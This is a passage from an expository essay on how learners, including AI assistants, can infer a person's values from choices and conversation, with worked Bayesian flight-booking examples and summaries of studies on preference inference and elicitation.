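She books the fast flight. Someone who cares mainly about time would do this with probability exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)), which is 0.88, and someone who cares mainly about money would do it with probability 0.12. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and divides by the total:

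0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

On her next trip she faces the same choice and books the fast flight again. The learner repeats the calculation from its new starting point:

0.88 × 0.88 / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98.

The table compares this with a learner that expects her to be more erratic and sets β to 0.5.

| | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of booking the fast flight if she cares mainly about time | 88% | 62% |
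| Chance of booking the fast flight if she cares mainly about money | 12% | 38% |
| Learner's belief in "time" after one fast booking | 88% | 62% |
| Learner's belief in "time" after two fast bookings | 98% | 73% |

The same two bookings leave one learner almost certain and the other only fairly confident. Neither can work out the right β from the traveller's bookings alone, because the formula contains β and U only as a product. A traveller who cares strongly about time but books carelessly will produce the same record as one who cares mildly but books carefully.

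The learner can also choose only among the possibilities it started with. If she booked the fast flight because the slow one stops at an airport where she once had a panic attack, a learner with β set to 2 would still become 98% sure that she cares mainly about time. This matters a great deal for tacit values, because she would not have told anyone to include avoiding that airport among the possibilities.

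### What a person wants and how she errs

The noisy-choice model takes it for granted that β is positive, so that people pick what they value more often than not. Her bookings cannot confirm this, because they fit both of these descriptions equally well:

- She wants the fast flight and usually picks what she wants.
- She wants the cheap flight and usually picks the opposite of what she wants.

Both β and U change sign between the top line and the bottom one, so their product and every choice the formula predicts stay the same.

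Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her skills and biases. They showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because the planner can be a fixed habit that produces exactly the behaviour the learner saw, whatever the person wants.

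If a person always acts in her own best interest, a learner can clear up much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described by observing her in enough different settings. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for errors, and show that even a learner that knows exactly what she would do in every situation cannot tell her wants from her errors. Watching her for longer therefore does not help. An assistant acting on her behalf could serve her badly, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

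Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether that would work here, measuring the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. By this measure, the perverse traveller is almost as simple as the sensible one, because the program that describes her needs only two more minus signs. Another short description is that the traveller's only goal is to do exactly what she does. Given a record of her behaviour, a programmer can write this goal in a line or two, with one point for each action she takes and none for any other.

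A sensible description of a person has to reproduce the same behaviour and also specify her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full description of one shopper would need the size of the effect for each thing she buys. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore tend to choose a useless one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the useless descriptions are among the shortest, provided that the programming language can briefly express steps such as changing a sign. They argued that sensible descriptions are longer, but did not prove it.

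People regularly work out what others want from what they do, and often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires shared assumptions that people did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what is reasonable to want and how one might reasonably pursue it. For instance, hardly anyone who saw a man burn his hand on a stove would think he meant to. A programmer could build such assumptions into a machine but would first have to state them, which is hard because people can recognise a mistake far more easily than they can define what a mistake is.

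Evolution might supply the missing assumptions, if people's biases are shortcuts that served their ancestors well. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to work out in practice, and object that it equates people's goals with evolution's. Owain Evans and his colleagues, among others, have built learners that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. These learners can correct for the biases their designers thought to include.

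It would also help if the traveller could say "I clicked on the wrong flight". Strictly speaking, her words are also behaviour, and the learner has to assume that she means them and is right. But most people would accept that assumption much more readily than a formula for her biases.

No developer will suppose that travellers want the opposite of what they book, but in practice a developer may still have to choose between two plausible explanations of the same bookings. A woman who never books a layover may hate layovers, or she may never have tried one and imagine them to be worse than they are. Her bookings would be the same either way, but an assistant should respect a dislike and might offer to correct a false belief.

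### When the learner's assumption is wrong

To infer a person's reward from their behaviour, the learner must make an assumption about how that reward led to the behaviour. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) introduces research on what happens when that assumption is false. The flight example shows that some false assumptions do far more damage than others.

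A wrong value of β can be fairly harmless. Suppose the traveller's true β is 0.5 and she books the fast flight 62% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 2 will infer a utility difference of 0.25 instead of 1. It will shrink all her other utility differences by the same factor, so it will still rank her options and estimate how much she would pay to save an hour correctly.

A wrong assumption about what she knew is worse. Suppose an hour of her time is worth €5 to her, and a website tells her that the cheap flight has a two-hour layover. She books it to save €40, but the layover turns out to be 20 hours. A learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she values her time at no more than €2 an hour, and will book her more long layovers.

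Repeated errors are also dangerous, because the noisy-choice model treats each one as an independent accident. If she always books whichever flight the website lists first, and ten times in a row that happens to be the fast one, a learner with β set to 2 will conclude, at odds of about 485 million to one, that she cares mainly about time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and his colleagues in which repeated errors misled learners that assumed errors were random. A sensible precaution is to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the list, and see whether her choices change.

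### Inferring motives from how people share

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis tested how far choices can reveal a person's motives towards others. In their game, a chooser picks one of two ways to give points to herself and another player, who cannot respond. A chooser who gives each player three points, when she could have had five and given the other player one, may be generous. Or she may feel uncomfortable being ahead, or not care.

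Their Bayesian model works like the flight calculation, except that it considers a continuous range of weights instead of two possibilities. The weights represent how much the chooser cares about her own points and the other player's. Fuller versions also include how much she dislikes being behind and being ahead. After each choice, the model uses the noisy-choice formula to raise the probability of weights that made that choice likely.

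In one experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters play the game and predicted what each would choose next. The researchers had programmed each character to favour something different: the highest total, its own points, a lead over the other player, or losing points. A single choice revealed little about which of these a character favoured. For example, three of the four characters took an option that gave the chooser four more points and the other player two more.

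The model's total score means that it gave an average probability of about 65% to the predictions people made, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested more than 15,000 rival models that sorted characters into a few fixed types, such as good and evil, and the best of these averaged only about 53%. So the participants seem to have judged the characters by degrees instead of assigning them to types. These figures measure how well the models matched people's expectations about the characters, not whether those expectations were correct.

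In the other experiment, 73 students played with each other, taking turns to choose and predict. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 formulas for how a person might value the points. The best single formula described each person with seven numbers and achieved 95% of the improvement over chance that they got by picking the best formula for each person separately. But when they allowed a second formula, it fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the first.

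A formula that predicts choices well may still get the motives wrong. To test for this, the researchers simulated players with known motives, had each make 60 choices, and fitted the winning formula to the results. The correlation between true and inferred weights was 0.86 for concern about the other player's points and 0.83 for self-interest, but only 0.60 for dislike of being ahead. It was below 0.40 for two of the numbers that describe how strongly people react to larger amounts. Real people's motives are probably harder to infer, since the simulated players chose exactly as the formula assumes.

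The choice of formula can also make one motive look like another. If the formula has no term for concern about the other player, generosity will look like a dislike of inequality. Stanley and colleagues found that students minded being ahead more than being behind, while most earlier studies had found the opposite. They attribute the difference partly to earlier formulas and games that could not separate the motives.

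Stanley and colleagues also found that a third of choosers put a negative weight on the other player's points, which they took as a sign of spite. But the students knew they might meet the same player again, and some may have been punishing a stingy partner to get better treatment later. They accept that this could explain part of the result. The game was designed to exclude strategy within a round, but the formula had no term for strategy across rounds, so any such punishment would look like spite.

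### The same choice on ten different days

Learners usually treat a person's choices as evidence of one settled set of values. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants read about two imaginary patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. They made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the details reordered so that people would be less likely to notice the repetition.

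In one comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Participants favoured the first patient in 53% of their answers.

The researchers analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. On comparisons where almost everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four comparisons that divided people, they did so between 86% and 90% of the time. This measure of test-retest agreement overstates people's consistency, because someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would still score about 59% on average. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on each of the six comparisons.

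Close calls seem to explain these changes of answer better than haste does, since people in the larger study took longer over the answers that departed from their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's choices and used them to score the patients, much as the formula for the head teacher scored job applicants. On the contested comparisons, people answered more consistently when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The noisy-choice model predicts this, since P(A) approaches one half as the utilities get closer. Part of the correlation may be an artifact, though, because the repeated answers helped determine the weights.

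Close calls are also the most informative questions a learner can ask, because they show where a person's priorities balance. A learner that avoids them will get reliable answers, but ones it could have guessed. It could instead ask about each close call several times, on different days, and treat split answers as information. A person who picks each patient half the time may be unsure, or she may think that both have an equal claim. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent, so a hospital could not simply go by her answer on any one day.

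The researchers also trained a separate computer model on each session and compared the models' predictions for a large set of new patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions, agreed about 74% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting them to so few choices, since each session had only about 60. Even when the researchers had a computer follow one fixed rule perfectly, models of its separate sessions agreed only about 88% of the time.

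### What the choices left out

A set of weights may misdescribe a person even if her answers never change. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American adults about the kidney task and asked them to think through three comparisons. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, in which equal increases in a factor do not always count equally. One participant considered whether a patient had children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Others counted a patient's waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

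Suppose a learner fits a simple weighted sum to the choices of the person with the yes-or-no rule. She favours a patient with one child over a patient with none, so the learner gives each child a positive weight. It then predicts that she will favour a patient with three children over a patient with one, but she would treat those two alike. With a more flexible formula and enough comparisons, the learner could learn her rule from her choices, but she explained it in a few sentences in the interview.

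People also gave different reasons for favouring patients who had waited a long time. Some thought these patients were in more urgent need, others considered how long they had already suffered, and others felt it was only fair to respect the queue. People with these different reasons could make identical choices in the study. They might disagree about a patient who had waited seven years but was in stable health, because she would be far ahead in the queue but have a less urgent need. A learner would have to include a case like this to tell them apart by their choices.

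Four participants changed their minds about what mattered as they talked. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not count, then began to consider it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Such preferences look at least partly *constructed*, meaning people formed them while answering instead of retrieving them from memory. Another six were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients could change their answer. A record of choices would contain only the patient each person picked, so it would give a decision that someone expected to lose sleep over the same weight as an easy one.

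The interviews also give only an indirect view of how people decide. Some participants may have made up a rule to explain a choice they had already made, and three choices per participant are too few to tell whether they did. The interviewer's questions may also have prompted some of the changes of mind. When the researchers showed participants five general strategies, many picked weighing each feature, but they could say only which features mattered more, not give exact weights. They revealed more about how they decided when discussing particular patients.

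These kidney allocations were all hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Both teams warn that the results might differ for people making real decisions. A learner trained on these answers would learn what people think should happen to briefly described patients. Real decisions have consequences, but they also reflect budgets, habits and temptations, and nobody has arranged the options so that a learner can separate these influences from the person's values.

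## What can be learned from conversation?

A record of a person's choices leaves out most of what she would mention if asked. In conversation she can explain a choice, object to a suggestion, or bring up something that was not among the options. But she may describe herself wrongly, and the listener's questions can affect what she says. How serious these problems are depends on which remarks the listener relies on.

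Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to help him find a care home for his mother. The table lists five things the assistant could learn from.

| What he says | Type of evidence | What he needs in order to say it |
|---|---|---|
| "Her safety comes first." | Stated principle | To know his own value and have words for it |
| "No, I wouldn't pick the safer home if she had to give up her dog." | Verdict on an invented case | A reaction to the case |
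| "We put Dad somewhere spotless and he hardly spoke to anyone again." | Story about a past decision | A memory |
| "No, not that one." | Correction | A sense that the suggestion is wrong |
| He mentions gardens three times, though nobody asked. | Unprompted remark | Only a willingness to talk |

He needs to know what he values only when he states a principle. In the other cases, he gives evidence, and the listener has to infer the value. The story about his father, for example, suggests that he cares more about company than cleanliness, even if he has never said so.

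Each type of evidence can mislead. He may misjudge how he would react to an invented case, or remember his father's last years as lonelier than they were. People also leave mistakes uncorrected, as they did with half of the false answers in Strandberg's survey. If he never mentions religion, he may not care about it, or may assume that every home has a chapel.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

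Computers have long been able to choose which example to show a person next, usually from a prepared list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instead let a language model, GPT-4, write its own questions.

The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a task and told it to ask a person informative questions that were easy to answer. This continued for five minutes, with GPT-4 seeing each answer before it wrote the next question. It then used the transcript to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each new case. The person judged the same cases separately. If GPT-4 put the chance of a yes at 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

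GPT-4 asked open questions in one version, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and invented borderline cases in a third. One task was to learn when a person thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 described someone stealing from a large company to feed their family. One participant replied that this would probably be fine, but that stealing the loaf to get back at the company would be a problem. The participant had brought up revenge unprompted, and GPT-4 could use that in its next question.

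The other tasks were to learn which online articles a person would want to read and which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and GPT-4 made its predictions from that paragraph. In the article task, two other groups rated existing articles that a computer had picked either at random or for variety. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method.

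GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after questioning them than before, although for email addresses only the invented cases made a significant difference. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs in all three tasks. For articles, open questions did significantly better than having people rate examples. People also found answering yes-or-no questions or judging cases less demanding than writing a paragraph.

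The stealing task is the most closely related to values of the three, and its results showed no significant advantage over a written paragraph. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Another possible explanation is that most people can say what they think about stealing bread in a paragraph.

In the email task, the paragraphs participants wrote made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". If GPT-4 had asked about a ".edu" address, the answer would have revealed the mistake immediately.

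### Choosing the next question

GPT-4 picked these questions without calculating how much it could expect to learn from each one. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added that calculation.

The traveller who cares mainly about either money or time can illustrate it. A learner can measure its uncertainty about her in bits. If one possibility has probability p and the other 1 − p, the uncertainty is

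−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when the two are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain. Suppose the learner asks whether she would take the cheap, slow flight or the expensive, fast one. Under the noisy-choice model with β set to 2, either answer will leave the learner 88% sure of what she cares about, which is an uncertainty of 0.53 bits. The question therefore has an *expected information gain* of 0.47 bits. Asking it again after she answers has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. A choice between a cheap, fast flight and an expensive, slow one has an expected gain of zero, because both kinds of traveller would answer the same way.

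In Handa and colleagues' system, a language model first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A statistical program keeps a large set of guesses about how much the person cares about each feature. It picks the comparison expected to reveal most about these preferences, and the language model turns this into a question with sample articles. After each answer, the program gives more weight to the guesses that made that answer likely.

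Handa and colleagues assigned about 40 people to each method. After five minutes of questions, each person chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Given the same answers, the statistical program predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did. The program's questions were also more useful than comparisons GPT-4 wrote without the program.

Tracking probabilities evidently helped, but the program could learn only about the ten features on its list. If a reader cares whether an article will upset her before bed, and the language model did not list this, comparisons will not reveal it. An open-ended question might, because her answer is not limited to the listed features.

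Newer systems refine the choice of questions. *VISTA* (2026) describes one that infers a person's values from a few survey answers. It picks the question that should best help it predict the answers it will need later, and stops when the best remaining question is expected to be much less useful than the best one was at the start, so the number of questions varies from person to person.

There is some evidence that such calculations pick sensible questions. For *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a graduate-level annotator compared 200 pairs of questions without seeing their scores. In 76.5% of the pairs, the annotator thought the question with the higher expected gain would better narrow down the possibilities. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a human study of a model trained to ask questions in a task involving images. The model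 asked about two fewer questions than the comparison model and got slightly better results, but it used more words and the rounds took about as long. Both tasks had a definite target, such as a particular image, so the researchers could check how close the questioning had come. Progress in learning a person's values is harder to measure because there is no such target.

### A month of small talk

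People also reveal values when nobody is asking about them. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions told it to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages, on subjects ranging from Thai food and computer games to exam stress and burnout.

Each participant also filled in a standard questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values with three questions each. The questions describe people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and participants rate how much each person is like them from 1 to 6. A language model then read the chats and answered the same 57 questions on each participant's behalf.

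The model gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random answers would be the same as the participant's 17% of the time, and would come within one point 44% of the time if people used all six answers equally often. Across the 19 values, the model's estimates correlated with the participants' own scores at about 0.58.

Coming within a point is a weak test when most people give similar answers. For the value of thinking for oneself, the model was within one point 75% of the time. But Yun and colleagues also measured agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and for this value it was 0.01. The model correctly predicted that participants liked to think for themselves, but not which of them cared about it most. Agreement was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41).

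The model tended to overestimate self-direction, which covers independence in thought and action, and to underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that training data biases language models towards openness and change. The topics of the chats may also have contributed. Participants were in their twenties, and many were starting degrees or careers, so they had decisions of their own to talk about. Only 6% of the topics that the researchers' software extracted from the chats concerned culture. Someone who visits a temple with her grandparents every week may never mention it to a chatbot that asks about her day.

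The model treated silence as evidence. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. The model also inferred that another man did not care about being wealthy because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. He had rated wealth 5, and called the inference "super forced".

Strong language also misled the model. One woman had written that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model inferred that avoiding shame was extremely important to her and answered 6, but she had answered 3 and said she didn't really care what others thought of her. People exaggerate when they text friends, so a learner has to account for how a person usually talks to judge how strongly they feel.

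In some cases, though, the model made connections that a questionnaire could not. One participant had never discussed national security, but he had talked about strategy games, the risks of AI and his plans for law school. The model put these together and gave the same rating he had given, a 5.

The questionnaire is also a self-report, so a mismatch does not prove that the model was wrong. One woman realised from the model's answers that she had misread the questions about leadership. Another thought she had chosen middling answers because Koreans tend to. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one from their questionnaire and five preferred the one from their chats.

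### Thirteen convinced people

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This was an opinion about AI in general, which some of them may have held before they encountered Day, and it does not measure accuracy. Yun and colleagues distinguish between how well an AI system seems to understand people and how well it does. At least eight of the 13 had preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the model's.

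Participants had also read the model's explanations, which were fluent and written in the first person, as if by the participant. The man who had rated national security 5 read that he did not think about it, and decided this was true. If he had then filled in the questionnaire again, his answers would have matched the model's more closely, even though the model had learned nothing more about him.

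Matching a person's style can make a model seem to understand them better. In another part of the study, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much AI-written answers to personal questions sounded like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. These ratings reflected both the content of the answers and their wording. Several participants praised the chat-based answers for getting their tone right, which a model can do while getting their values wrong.

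### Asking what a person pays attention to

Klingefjord's interview method falls between direct questioning and small talk. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) point out that asking people for their values tends to produce slogans, rules or single words such as "honesty". Two people who say they value honesty may mean different things. One may watch for claims that go beyond her evidence, while the other watches for ways a friend could misunderstand him.

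One method uses a chatbot built on GPT-4 to ask people what they pay attention to when making a hard choice. It keeps only the considerations that matter to the person for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend has to check that it is open, but she may also look for a place quiet enough for a real conversation. The method would keep only the second consideration, because it reflects what she cares about.

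When someone gets stuck or answers with a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects, or ask for a story about a time when they lived by the value. If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone they admire and what that person would notice. At the end, it writes a card that the user can edit, with a title and a short list of things to attend to.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Participants discussed how ChatGPT should respond to one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. The process typically took 15 minutes. 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89% said that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

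One woman's conversation contains almost every type of evidence in the care-home table. She began with the principle that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion because she had been more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been and said she now thinks about how others would feel.

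The chatbot wrote her a card called "Religious Adherence". It listed religious beliefs, loyalty and the consequences of not following one's faith, but left out her fear and her concern for other people. She agreed with it, then objected that ChatGPT should not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow their religions. This correction revealed that she wanted people to follow Christianity, while the card was about following whatever religion one has.

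Ericsson and Simon's work gives some support to asking people what they paid attention to, but they meant reports made during a task or just after it, and this woman was remembering her time in college. What people pay attention to can also differ from what influences them, as it did for the family doctors in Harries's second study.

People in the trial endorsed their cards, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not test whether the cards would predict anyone's choices. People may endorse a card rather easily. When two participants had similar values, the software merged their cards, and 95% of participants said that the merged card represented them well. The merging may have been very accurate, or people may accept any sympathetic description that comes close.

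Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants some cards from conversations about the request they had discussed and some from conversations about the other two requests. Participants judged 38% of each kind wise to apply to their own request. Klingefjord and colleagues took this as a sign that the cards generalise to new situations, but cards that sounded wise whatever the subject would produce the same figures. Reilly and Doherty's test, in which people have to pick out their own description from among other people's, would be stricter.

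### A request is also a choice

A learner that has both people's words and their choices needs a way to combine them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes treating an utterance as a choice among the things a person could have said. The learner works out what each possible utterance would lead a machine to do, then applies the noisy-choice model by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the utterance with the best result.

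A robot can learn from what a person did not say. If someone tells it "Do not go into the water", it could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the robot can infer that the speaker wants it to reach its destination by another route.

To extend the flight calculation, suppose the traveller's record contains one booking, for the expensive, fast flight, and she now writes to her assistant, "get me the cheapest". Assume she could instead have written "get me the fastest", and the assistant would have booked whichever flight she asked for. As before, each flight has a utility of 2 if it suits what she mainly cares about and 1 if it does not.

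If she picks her words as reliably as her flights, with β set to 2, someone who cares mainly about money will ask for the cheapest with probability 0.88. Someone who cares mainly about time will do so with probability 0.12. To combine the two pieces of evidence, the learner multiplies their probabilities under each possibility. Its belief that she cares mainly about time is

0.5 × 0.88 × 0.12 / (0.5 × 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.5.

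The request cancels out the evidence from the booking. If she had two fast bookings on record, the learner would still be 88% sure she cares mainly about time.

The learner can trust her words and her bookings to different degrees. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each type of evidence. With β fixed at 2 for bookings, the table shows how the learner's belief that she cares mainly about time changes with β for words.

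| Evidence | β = 1 for words | β = 2 for words | β = 4 for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| The request and one fast booking | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| The request and two fast bookings | 95% | 88% | 50% |

From the same request and two bookings, one learner is almost certain that she cares about time and another cannot tell. The formula does not determine the right β for words. Research on introspection offers some guidance, since people report concrete considerations such as price fairly well. A learner could also check how well her past requests predicted whether she was happy with the result.

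Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given her values. If she asks for the cheapest flight because she has just paid a large bill, and then books a cheap hotel for the same reason, the learner will wrongly count the two choices as separate evidence that she is thrifty.

The learner also makes an assumption about what else she could have said, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it can get this wrong because it never sees the list of alternatives. This mistake is likely when values are tacit. Suppose the learner assigns a 50% probability to her minding long layovers. It assumes that she considered writing "the cheapest without a long layover", and that she would leave out the layover condition 10% of the time if she minded layovers and 90% of the time if she didn't. When she writes only "the cheapest", the probability that she minds falls to 10%.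 But if layovers never crossed her mind, she would have written the same thing either way, and the probability should have stayed at 50%. A learner should be cautious about drawing conclusions from what a person leaves out, unless she has shown that she knows to mention it.

It also matters whether a customer's request is about one trip or her general preferences. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, a learner that records only the booking may conclude that she likes expensive flights, but her words suggest that the airline mattered more. Lin and colleagues built a model in which a request both picks out a flight and describes what the speaker wants in general.

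Researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one player described flights and another tried to book the right one. They tested a model on the 91 highest-scoring games and trained it on the rest. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the messages only as descriptions of flights. So the way people word a request can help a learner predict what they will want next time. However, the researchers gave the players who described flights a list of preferences to communicate, such as how much to favour or avoid each airline. These players therefore knew exactly what they were supposed to want, unlike a person with a tacit value.

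### When the question supplies the answer

Combining what people say with what they choose helps only if the words are their own. In the conversation about abortion, the chatbot asked the woman whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She replied that it helped her to be more confident and more aligned in her values. She had brought up the Bible herself, but the chatbot had introduced confidence and alignment. If it had asked what happens when she consults the Bible, she might have talked about comfort, guilt, or her mother.

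People find it especially hard to reject a flattering suggestion. Earlier in the conversation, the chatbot had told her that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection". This may be true, but few people would deny it about themselves. Her story could also be read less flatteringly, as showing that she judges others for a choice she would once have made. A chatbot that never suggests unflattering readings will not test whether they are right.

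If developers improve an interviewer by checking how many people feel well represented, they will unintentionally favour versions that describe people kindly. They would do better to check whether the description predicts people's judgments about cases the interview did not cover.

Li and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had changed people's minds. For each case, they compared the share of people who said yes among those GPT-4 had questioned with the share among those who had written a paragraph, and found no difference. This is reassuring about leading questions, at least in five-minute conversations about articles, email addresses and bread. But the shares would also have stayed the same if the questions had pushed some people towards yes and about as many towards no.

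Klingefjord and colleagues ran a larger risk of swaying participants in the second part of their study, where they asked which values were wiser than others. They instructed GPT-4 to write stories about people who moved from one value to another and to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants then said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they do not know by how much. An experimenter could measure this effect by giving half the participants a story in which the change runs the other way.

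With a single person, a learner can offer two or more contrasting suggestions and ask which, if any, is closest to her view. It can also ask for her view before giving its own, as Yun and colleagues recommend.

Even a careful conversation may leave a person with a value she did not have before. Participants in the Klingefjord study said they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them. Some had probably found words for something they already cared about. Others may have formed a view during the conversation, like the four people in the kidney interviews who changed their minds about what mattered as they talked.

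A learner cannot tell from the conversation alone whether a person already held a value or formed it while talking, but it can compare the value with her choices before and after. A value she already held should fit the choices she made before anyone asked. One she formed while talking may not fit them, and the learner should not use it to reinterpret her past. The learner could still return a week later with new cases. If her verdicts then follow the value, it has become part of how she judges, even if she first formed it in the conversation.

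## Which predicts a person better, their words or their past choices?

A person's words and past choices may suggest different values. A learner can compare the two by checking which better predicts what she does next. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this directly, using choices between gambles.

### Thirteen lotteries and one instruction

The economists Ellis and Huang asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy because one lottery was clearly better. Five were hard, with more outcomes and similar average payments. The other six tested for inconsistencies that economists often find in choices about risk.

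Each participant then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing, which had to take at least a minute. Afterwards they chose one lottery from each of 13 new, similar pairs. They did not know that the researchers would use these choices to check the AI's predictions, so they had no reason to make their choices fit the instruction.

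Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's 13 new choices from either their 13 earlier choices or the instruction they had written. Participants had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly, because their bonus could come from a lottery that the AI had picked using either source. Ellis and Huang excluded people who had pasted in text or written something useless, such as "select A", and analysed the remaining 267.

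| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two of their easy choices | 68% |
| Their written instruction | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
| Their 13 choices | 74% |
| Their 13 choices, analysed with a standard economic formula instead of an AI | 75% |

Claude predicted participants better from their past choices than from the instruction, by three percentage points. That is less than half a choice out of 13, but the difference was too consistent to put down to chance. When Claude knew nothing about the participant, it was right 65% of the time. The instruction raised this by six points and the past choices raised it by nine.

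Two choices could be as useful as the whole instruction if they came from the hard pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistencies. Claude learned less from easy pairs because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

The experiment took 27 minutes on average, so it shows how well choices predict what a person will do a few minutes later. If someone felt cautious that afternoon, both sets of choices would reflect it, but her choices next month might not.

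### Why the instructions fell short

When Claude wrote its own description of a participant's preferences from the 13 choices, predictions based on that description were nearly as good as predictions based on the choices themselves. So most of the useful information in the choices could be put into words, even though the participants had not managed to do it. Similarly, an articulate observer can describe what McDowell's kind person responds to better than the kind person can.

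Ellis and Huang conclude that people had difficulty putting their preferences into words, but some may not have tried very hard. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, about two sentences, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. The advantage of choices over instructions was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, and Ellis and Huang accept that this could reflect either the ability or the willingness to write a useful instruction. They could separate the two by paying some participants more for a detailed instruction and seeing how much of the gap remained.

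Ellis and Huang's participants may also have struggled because they had to think of the considerations themselves. The people in Morris's study of homes, who described their own priorities well, had a list of features to rate.

Not every AI model was good at writing descriptions either. GPT-5.4 predicted correctly 71% of the time with descriptions it wrote itself and 74% of the time with descriptions Claude wrote.

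The better predictor varied from person to person. Claude predicted 46% of participants better from their choices, 28% better from their instruction, and 27% equally well from both. With only 13 predictions per person, one lucky guess could move someone from one group to another, so these figures probably exaggerate the differences between people.

Choices had a larger advantage among people who departed from *expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Suppose a woman prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one. The researchers then divide both probabilities by four, leaving her with a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. According to the theory, she should still prefer the smaller prize. She preferred it before because

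U(smaller prize) > 0.8 × U(larger prize),

and dividing both sides by four doesn't change which is greater. Yet many people switch.

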